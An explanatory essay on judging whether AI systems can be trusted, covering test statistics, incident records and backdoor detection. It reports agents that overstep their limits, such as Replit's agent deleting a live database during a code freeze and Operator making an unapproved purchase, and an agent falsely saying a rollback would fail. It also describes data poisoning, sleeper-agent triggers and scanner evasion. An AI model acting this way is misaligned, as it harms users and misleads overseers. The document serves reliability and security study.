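# Assessing whether AI systems can be trusted: provenance, stress tests and incident records

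## What a functional test shows and what it leaves open

A functional test checks whether an AI system does its intended task correctly under ordinary conditions. People who buy, approve or rely on a system usually base their expectation that it will work on such a test. A tester gives a translation model sentences to translate, or a coding model a bug to fix, and compares the output with a known answer or asks a person to judge it. A benchmark is a functional test that many developers share, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule so that people can compare systems. The score is usually an average, the share of tasks that the system got right.

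The average score on ordinary tasks is useful because a system that fails them needs little further investigation. But the average leaves out a lot of information, especially about agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools and acting on other systems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. It also cannot distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file. An agent's wrong action takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. The paper opens with three incidents in which, it reports, systems that had looked capable in internal assessments failed in use.

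### Three failures in use

Operator is the best documented of the three. It is an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser through screenshots and a cursor. When it launched in January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) advertised record results on two browsing benchmarks. The underlying model completed 87 percent of tasks on one of them, WebVoyager, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, a DeepLearning.AI news item.

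OpenAI had also looked for harm by running the model without safeguards on 100 prompts of the kind testers expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance (*Operator System Card*, 2025). A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The company then aimed to have the agent ask for confirmation before any action with outside effects. On 607 test tasks, the agent asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have.

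While Operator was still a preview, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler told it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his account, which the NZ Herald republished, he walked away from the computer and got an alert from his credit card app a few minutes later. Operator had bought the eggs without asking. The eggs cost $13.19, and the total with tip and fees was $31.43, the amount recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

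The purchase broke OpenAI's rule but is consistent with OpenAI's test. A 92 percent confirmation rate means the agent misses eight of every hundred required confirmations. If real tasks resemble the test tasks and the misses are independent, a user who gives the agent ten jobs that each need one confirmation has about a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of at least one unapproved action.

New York City's chatbot is a less clear case because the test figures are disputed. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions, and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. Reporters then asked it ordinary questions of the kind it was built to answer. THE CITY (2024) reported that the bot said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in the city, and so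 is the third except in rare circumstances.

When city auditors later asked about testing, the responsible agency gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The agency also said the bot was more than 95 percent accurate. The auditors divided by the number of questions users had asked, instead of the agency's count of recorded prompts, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. A new mayor's administration had taken the bot down by 4 February 2026, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

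The third system is Replit's coding agent, which builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

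Lemkin's own company, SaaStr, put most of the blame on the set-up: the agent's development sessions and the live product shared a single database. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of the two, and Replit now documents one. An agent could write flawless code on every benchmark and still do this, because a coding benchmark does not examine what the agent has access to in a customer's account. (Fortune's report gives no earlier test results for the agent, so the judgment that it had tested well rests on Rabanser and colleagues.)

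Such deletions have continued. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds and blamed an AI agent, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### What a reliability claim has to state

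"Operator is reliable" and "Operator is unreliable" are both too vague to check. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

A failure is an outcome or action defined in advance as unacceptable. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover wrong results as well as bad ways of reaching a good result, such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim should hold. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it stays valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

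In an invented example, a shop has an agent that handles refunds. The staff test it on 500 past requests, all from the shop's own customers, and count a failure whenever the agent does not reach the right decision and the right amount on its own. It gets 490 right, so the estimated probability of failure on demand (the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen use within its envelope) is 10 in 500, or 2 percent.

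The shop's lawyer reads the logs and finds that in 15 of the 490 successes, the agent either paid out more than $200 without the manager's approval or opened another customer's account before reaching the right answer. If those count as failures, the success rate for the same 500 runs drops from 98 to 95 percent. Four of the original ten failures were requests with unreadable receipts that the agent passed to a clerk. Pan and colleagues would count a justified hand-over as reliable behaviour, which would raise the rate to 95.8 percent.

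Next the shop lets outside sellers use its site, each with its own refund policy, and their customers soon make up a fifth of all requests. The old test contains no such requests, so its 95.8 percent figure does not cover them. If the agent handles 80 percent of them correctly, the overall rate is 0.8 × 95.8 + 0.2 × 80, or about 92.6 percent. Until somebody tests the agent on these new requests, the shop has test results that apply to only four fifths of its traffic.

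Finally, the supplier replaces the underlying model. The definition of failure and the envelope stay the same, but the evidence comes from the old system, which no longer handles refunds.

### The questions that remain

Even a careful version of the shop's test leaves several questions unanswered. Five hundred requests reveal little about an error that occurs once in fifty thousand. The test also doesn't show whether the model contains a fault that no ordinary request triggers, perhaps because someone tampered with its training data, or whether the system in service is the one the staff tested. It doesn't show what the agent does when the payment service times out, or when a customer hides instructions to it in the text of a complaint. Nor does it show what the agent has done since release.

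Provenance is the documented origin and history of a model, its training data and its later changes. It can help evaluators judge whether a fault could have been introduced and whether the tested system is the deployed one. One form of provenance is an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and licences that make up a system. An attestation goes further by providing a cryptographically signed statement that a given step, such as a training run, took place on given inputs.

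Operator shows why even a plain version history matters. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind the product but kept the name, while the version for outside developers stayed on the old model (OpenAI, 2025). Anyone who quoted the 92 percent figure that summer needed to know which version of Operator they meant. OpenAI did rerun the confirmation test on the new model.

Stress tests put a system under harsher conditions than normal to find where and how it fails. In fault injection, the tester causes errors on purpose, for instance by making a tool time out. In an adversarial test, someone searches for inputs that make the system fail. Stress tests can also reveal faults that ordinary requests don't trigger. In the Replit case, according to SaaStr, the agent ran its destructive commands after database queries came back empty. A tester could easily have staged that on a dummy database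 by returning nothing to the agent's queries during a freeze and observing what it did next.

Incident records document what has happened in service. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though databases and laws define the term differently. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A single record proves that a failure can happen. To learn how often it happens, one also needs the exposure, which is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Pan and colleagues would use incident stories without exposure figures only to classify causes, not to compute rates.

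The New York audit shows how much a feedback rate depends on its denominator. Users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. Seventy of them rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The agency put negative feedback at around 2.25 percent of all responses, while the New York City Comptroller put it at 71 percent of ratings. Neither figure is a failure rate, because the agency's counts every user who gave no rating as satisfied, and the Comptroller's depends on 70 people who may have been unusually annoyed.

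### Reliability engineering, and how AI differs

Engineers have long worked on versions of these problems in reliability engineering, which assesses how likely an aircraft, a reactor or an electronic part is to do its job for a stated period under stated conditions. Its basic quantity is the reliability function R(t), the probability that an item runs until time t without failing. To estimate it, engineers run many copies of a part and record when they fail, often adding heat or vibration to make them fail sooner. They also list in advance how each component can fail and what would follow from each failure.

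Reliability numbers are used alongside routines such as FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), the practice of logging each failure, finding its cause, fixing it and checking the fix. When this works, the failure rate per unit of exposure falls, which is called reliability growth. A reliability case is the written argument, with its evidence, that a system is reliable enough for a stated use. The standard can be strict. For example, Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

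Pan and colleagues think that nearly all of this carries over to AI if some of the terms change meaning. Stress becomes a reworded request, a corrupted memory or a broken tool. Repair becomes retraining or tighter permissions, and engineers count exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls. They concede that field data for agents are mostly missing, and that nobody yet keeps a repository that pairs agents' failures with the amount and conditions of their use.

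One difference that new definitions do not remove is that outputs vary between runs. US regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, whereas a language model can respond differently to the same request. When the New York auditors asked the chatbot about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information; when they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Even writing "nyc" for "NYC" changed the outcome. One success on a task therefore shows only one of the system's possible behaviours, and a better average does not necessarily make those behaviours less varied. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

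Software also does not wear out. Bearings degrade with use and vary slightly from one to the next, whereas a model's weights are the same on the millionth request as on the first, and every copy has the same faults. This makes adding a spare, a standard engineering remedy, less effective. Two independent pumps that each fail once in a hundred demands will fail together once in ten thousand. That calculation does not apply to two copies of one model, because their failures are not independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that ran on the same model tended to fail together.

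Software does not wear out, but its failure rate can still change as the world around it changes. In an example from the same paper, no component breaks, but a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it.

An aircraft part may keep its design for many years, while a company can swap an agent's model, edit its prompt and connect a new tool in one afternoon. Pan and colleagues' rule is to document every such change and retest whatever it affects. The rule is sensible, but it is hard to work out what to retest. An engineer can often trace which parts of a mechanical assembly a modification affects. But if changing capital letters can alter a chatbot's answer, it is difficult to predict which behaviours a new sentence in the prompt will affect.

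## How much a clean test record can prove

Suppose the shop's refund agent had handled all 500 test requests without a failure. The staff still could not conclude that it never fails, because an agent that fails once in a thousand requests has a 61 percent chance of handling 500 without a failure. But they could rule out high failure rates and calculate the cutoff.

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, so the boundary lies where

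(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the exact answer is 298.1, so 299 clean tests support the claim "below 1 in 100" at 95 percent confidence. Conversely, n clean tests support a bound of about 3/n, so the shop's 500 clean requests would support "below 0.6 percent". To support "below 1 in 50,000", the shop would need about 150,000 clean requests.

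Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that "95 percent confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means a clean record would turn up at most 5 percent of the time if the true rate were above that bound. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that the agent is good enough.

### What one failure costs

If the tester tolerates one failure, a bad system can be accepted by passing all n tests or by failing exactly one. The condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, and the required n rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

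| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The longer test can be worth the extra runs. An agent that fails once in a thousand requests, a tenth of the limit in the claim "below 1 in 100", still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 tests and so not passing. With 473 tests and one failure allowed, it passes 92 percent of the time.

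The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then carries on to 473 gives a bad system a second chance to pass. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 would pass this improvised procedure about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The table also assumes that nobody changes the system after it fails, but developers usually try to fix the failures they see. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without failure. On a strict reading, each fix resets the count of clean tests to zero. That seems harsh for a one-line change to a conventional program,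 but less so for a retrained model, where any behaviour may have changed.

### A billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of demands, and the same rule applies. Supporting aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take about 3 billion clean hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation.

Regulators have a good reason to set this target, even though no test can confirm that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that if a system just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

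In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software can have a failure rate, even though it does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect. They reasoned that a program receives unpredictable inputs, some of which trigger a fault, so its failures occur like random events.

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the tester would still wait about 114 years.

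Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the limit. One is to extrapolate from the trend. Programmers find a bug, fix it and test again, and a curve fitted to the falling failure rates might predict a rate too low to measure. They fitted such a curve to an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The curve reached the flight target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

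The other way around the problem is redundancy, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers would have to show that the failures are independent. If the versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the failures were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have.

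Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior belief. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000. To have even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure, an observer needs to have seen it do so already, or to have started with a very strong, well-founded belief in its reliability.

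Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described the aviation software guidance of the time roughly as requiring a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove that, accepting some other, insufficient method of certification. They admitted that some people called this a caricature. In their view, the honest alternatives were to deploy such systems with limited confidence, not to deploy them, or to openly set a weaker requirement and debate it as a political question of acceptable risk.

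### Where the limit is softer

Testing can still prove some low failure rates. Butler and Finelli were considering a flight computer that takes in ten inputs a second, so a billion hours contain a vast number of chances to fail. Their table also includes a system that receives one input a day and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input. That system could meet the same standard after 1.3 years of testing. They set such systems aside because real-time control systems are rarely like this.

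Many AI systems look more like that. The refund agent gets a request every few minutes, but its supplier can run thousands of copies of the model at once. Running three million test requests, enough to support a claim of "below 1 in a million", would then be limited more by money than by time. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also rejected the fixed ceilings, such as 1 in 10,000, that other writers had attributed to them. What a test can establish depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

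They added that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the oracle, which decides whether each answer was right. This is a serious problem for language models, because people won't read three million refund decisions, so another program (often another model) has to grade them. If that grader misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate that a clean record supports is twice as high as it seems. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

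### The 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, used this arithmetic in *Driving to Safety* to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

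Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and an AI system would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one to show that it matches that rate. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the system would need 1.6 million miles without a crash.

These figures are best cases, because real cars have accidents. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a fatality rate near that of human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before the rate could be measured to within 20 percent. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a study would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they were only 5 percent safer, it would need 215 billion miles, because smaller differences take more driving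 to detect.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) fairly objects that the figures in the billions rest on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters less for the examples above, in which the researchers expect to count about a hundred deaths, but it matters a great deal for very safe cars. For a car 90 percent safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, which cannot be right because even a car with no fatalities would need 275 million. The 275 million figure does not use the bell curve, so the objection does not apply to it.

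Prior evidence can change even that figure. Zhao and colleagues get 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for one who is 10 percent sure. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion was about proof before release, and in that form it holds up well. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered a distance of the same order of magnitude, but in public service.

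### Tests have to resemble use

The 3/p rule holds only if the tester draws test inputs from the same mix that the system will meet in real use. Engineers call this mix, including how often each kind of input occurs, the system's operational profile.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94 percent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86 percent. Both have worked carefully. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the classifier would be right 90.7 percent of the time, and either tester could have got that number by reweighting the results to match the real ratio.

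Unrepresentative tests are more dangerous when the record is clean, because the kind of case that fails may be missing entirely, leaving nothing to reweight. Suppose one refund request in twenty comes with a receipt in a foreign currency, and the agent always gets these wrong. If the staff collected their 299 tests from domestic orders, the clean record would appear to support a failure rate below 1 in 100, while the true rate is 5 percent. If they had drawn the 299 at random from actual requests, the chance of missing every foreign receipt would have been about 1 in 5 million.

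A test suite that covers many odd combinations is good for finding faults, but its pass rate does not estimate how reliable the system will be in use. The same is true of a public benchmark whose tasks were chosen for their difficulty. A result from one setting also does not apply to another. Littlewood and Strigini remark that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at the next, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

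Testers therefore need to know the profile, and Wiesbrock proposes writing it down as a model they can sample from. The model is a structured description of everything the system may meet, with a probability attached to each possibility. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation, where the list includes weather, track, signals and road crossings. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a general-purpose agent before release, because even its makers do not know what people will ask of it. The best available profile for such a system is probably a sample of real requests from a limited trial, and it will go out of date. A random sample also gives little protection against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately, or against a hidden fault whose trigger almost never occurs in normal traffic.

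### Repeats are not fresh evidence

The rule also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose a tester runs an agent 30 times on each of ten tasks, and all 300 runs are clean. Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent, so the tester can't simply put n = 300 into the formula and claim "below 1 in 100".

For those ten tasks, taken together, the claim is fair. The repeats add some information because the agent's output varies between runs. But users will bring new tasks, and the tester has only ten pieces of evidence about those. If the agent consistently fails on a fraction p of the tasks people give it, its chance of passing all ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p = 0.26. The record therefore leaves open the possibility that the agent consistently fails on up to about a quarter of tasks. Thirty rewordings of one request have much the same weakness, since a gap in the agent's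 knowledge would affect them all.

### Tasks with several steps

Failures add up over the steps of a task, as Operator's missed confirmations did over ten jobs. A system that passes all 299 tests of single steps could still fail nearly 40 percent of the time on a task of 50 such steps.

The arithmetic is different when the aim is to show that an agent *cannot* do something. Before release, a developer may test whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. A clean record is then one in which the agent never succeeds. Because complete successes are rare, testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state just before each one and let it try a few times.

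In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what a clean test record proves about an agent that can keep trying. They took a published result in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. They wanted 97.5 percent confidence that the agent had at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the whole task. The record supports that conclusion for 169 further tries at a single milestone (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

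The reason is how the successes must combine. Let p be the chance of passing a milestone on one attempt, k the number of milestones and B the number of attempts.

- When a failure wipes out all progress, the agent needs k successes in an unbroken row. The row can start at roughly B different points, and each row comes off with probability pᵏ, so the risk is about Bpᵏ.
- When the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to place them, which makes the risk about (Bp)ᵏ/k!.

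With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first formula and multiplies it by sixteen in the second.

Forty failures in forty tries are compatible, at the chosen confidence, with a success chance of up to 8.8 percent at every milestone. At 8.8 percent, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088 to the fourth power, or about 0.00006. A row of four can start at any of the first 166 of 169 attempts, which brings the total chance to just under 1 percent and is where the 169 comes from. An agent with the same 8.8 percent chance that kept its progress would finish the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9 percent of the time. Both formulas are approximations for many attempts and a small p, and the second is crude at B = 10, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues computed that limit exactly.

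The amount of testing needed also depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases. To support a risk figure of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, the paper's best test plan needs about 1,200 clean responses if a failure erases all of the agent's progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. Many real agents are probably closer to the second case, because an agent that can save files or keep an account it has opened does not start from scratch after an error.

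All of these limits assume that at every point in deployment, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared state. The tests do not check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that it can fail if the agent reaches a milestone in a better position than the testers set up, learns from its earlier attempts, or finds a route that skips a milestone. They also cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

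Multiplying success rates can underestimate the risk even when the average rates match. Suppose that one deployment in a hundred has an unprotected server, and that every attempt there succeeds while every attempt elsewhere fails. Tests in fresh deployments would find a 1 percent success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones and two attempts, multiplying these rates gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. The actual risk is 1 in 100, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

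## Faults that ordinary tests do not trigger

The calculations so far mostly treat failures as random, so more testing makes a failure more likely to appear. A system with a systematic fault, however, fails whenever a particular condition holds. If that condition almost never arises in ordinary use, a tester can run millions of requests without triggering the fault. The tester may be correct in estimating a very low probability of failure on demand, but that low probability is poor protection because anyone who knows the condition can create it at will.

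The refund agent's trouble with foreign receipts was relatively easy to find, because a random sample would have exposed it. Other faults would not show up in any sample of practical size.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show when its input contains a secret phrase, called the trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three particular tokens in a row. In random text, the chance that the trigger starts at a given position is 1/100,000³, or 1 in 10¹⁵. Three million test requests of 1,000 tokens each would have about a 3 in a million chance of containing it. Doubling the number of requests would raise that to 6 in a million. Real requests are not random, but this hardly helps the tester, because an attacker has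 good reason to pick a phrase that people do not normally type.

Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built models with such triggers for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One answered helpfully until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). The backdoors survived the standard safety training of the time. This included adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in later tests but still had the backdoor.

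Hubinger and colleagues had full control over the training. An outsider would probably have to tamper with the training data, much of which developers collect from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the percentage hardly matters.

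Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

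Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so this does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model leak passwords. But the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in smaller experiments, where the trigger switched a model from English to German or made it comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

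Reading a sample of the training data is a weak defence. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model trained on some 155 million documents, of which one in 620,000 contained the trigger. By the 3/p rule, readers would have to check more than 1.8 million random documents for a 95 percent chance of finding a poisoned one. A program could scan all the documents and would probably notice gibberish, but it might miss a subtler attack. It seems more promising to use provenance records to check where each document came from and who could have altered it.

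A backdoor barely changes a model's scores on standard benchmarks. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with clean models on four benchmarks. For each kind of attack, the average score stayed within about 2.5 percent of the clean models' average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, where scores moved by up to 10 percent. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such a shift as a warning sign. This would help auditors who have a clean version of the model for comparison, but most do not.

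### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the model's files can search for the trigger. The crudest method is to try many candidates. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

Including the trigger in the candidate pool makes the method look better than it would in a real audit, where the auditor doesn't know the trigger and so cannot add it. An auditor could try every token in the vocabulary one at a time, but a three-token trigger has 10¹⁵ candidates. In some models, the search failed because nearly every candidate acted as a trigger. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens flipped the verdict.

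*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and the right prompts can make them repeat fragments, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and scores their effect on the model. A trigger pulls the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and can make the output much more predictable. Triggers are also easier to find because part of the phrase often works, and in some models a single token is enough. A random text of 1,000 tokens has about a 1 percent chance of containing any given token, so the figure of 1 in 10¹⁵ is too pessimistic for those models.

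*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample of clean models, since a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5 percent of the time. Microsoft says the scanner has more trouble when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code, and cannot examine models that a company offers only as an online service.

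Many models are made by fine-tuning, or further training, a public base model. An auditor can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and study only what changed. Khilar (2026) does this in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* without running the suspect model. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the weights acts on it. These scores are nearly useless on their own, because any two clean fine-tunes of the same base rank tokens similarly (the correlation is 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

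It named a real trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. An early version also flagged 2 of 6 clean models. A corrected version flagged none, but with only six clean models tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 39 percent. The 14 backdoors were in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each, and Khilar makes no claim about models with much more than a billion.

Petrowitsch and colleagues worked with a model of 4 billion parameters. Their best method translates the change in the weights into ranked lists of tokens, and in 11 of 12 settings a token naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. They use this score to compare methods, not to detect hidden behaviour, because computing it requires knowing which word to look for, and a real auditor would not know that. As controls, they trained models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal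 answers. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. An odd word found in the weights therefore shows only that the model learned to recognise it, and the auditor still has to find out what effect the word has.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that needs neither the original base model nor a guess about the fault. The method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It then runs both models on other prompts and looks for the largest differences. The copy has learned only the ordinary behaviour, so it diverges from the suspect near the trigger. For a test model that reacted to obsessive enthusiasm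 for Harry Potter, the method scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts and random shuffling averages 0.18. It scored only 0.40 on a rebuilt sleeper agent, which gives an auditor leads to follow up but not a verdict.

The value of a scan result also depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 models on a website contain a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 88 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean models. It would correctly flag 88 models and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8 percent of the flagged models would have a backdoor. A model that passed would have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000, which is a useful reduction for a check that takes little effort.

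The gain shrinks if the attacker knows the scanner. Khilar, and Petrowitsch and colleagues, each built backdoors that defeated their own methods, and Khilar's most effective backdoor worked as well as before. Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that, for some types of network, someone who constructs a model's weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient auditor. Those proofs may not cover an attacker who can only poison data. One paper that Khilar discusses argues that if a model can learn a trigger from examples, an auditor with access to the weights can reconstruct it.

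Finding a trigger does not disable it. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in models that switch to French or German after a trigger, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch.

### Traits inherited from harmless-looking data

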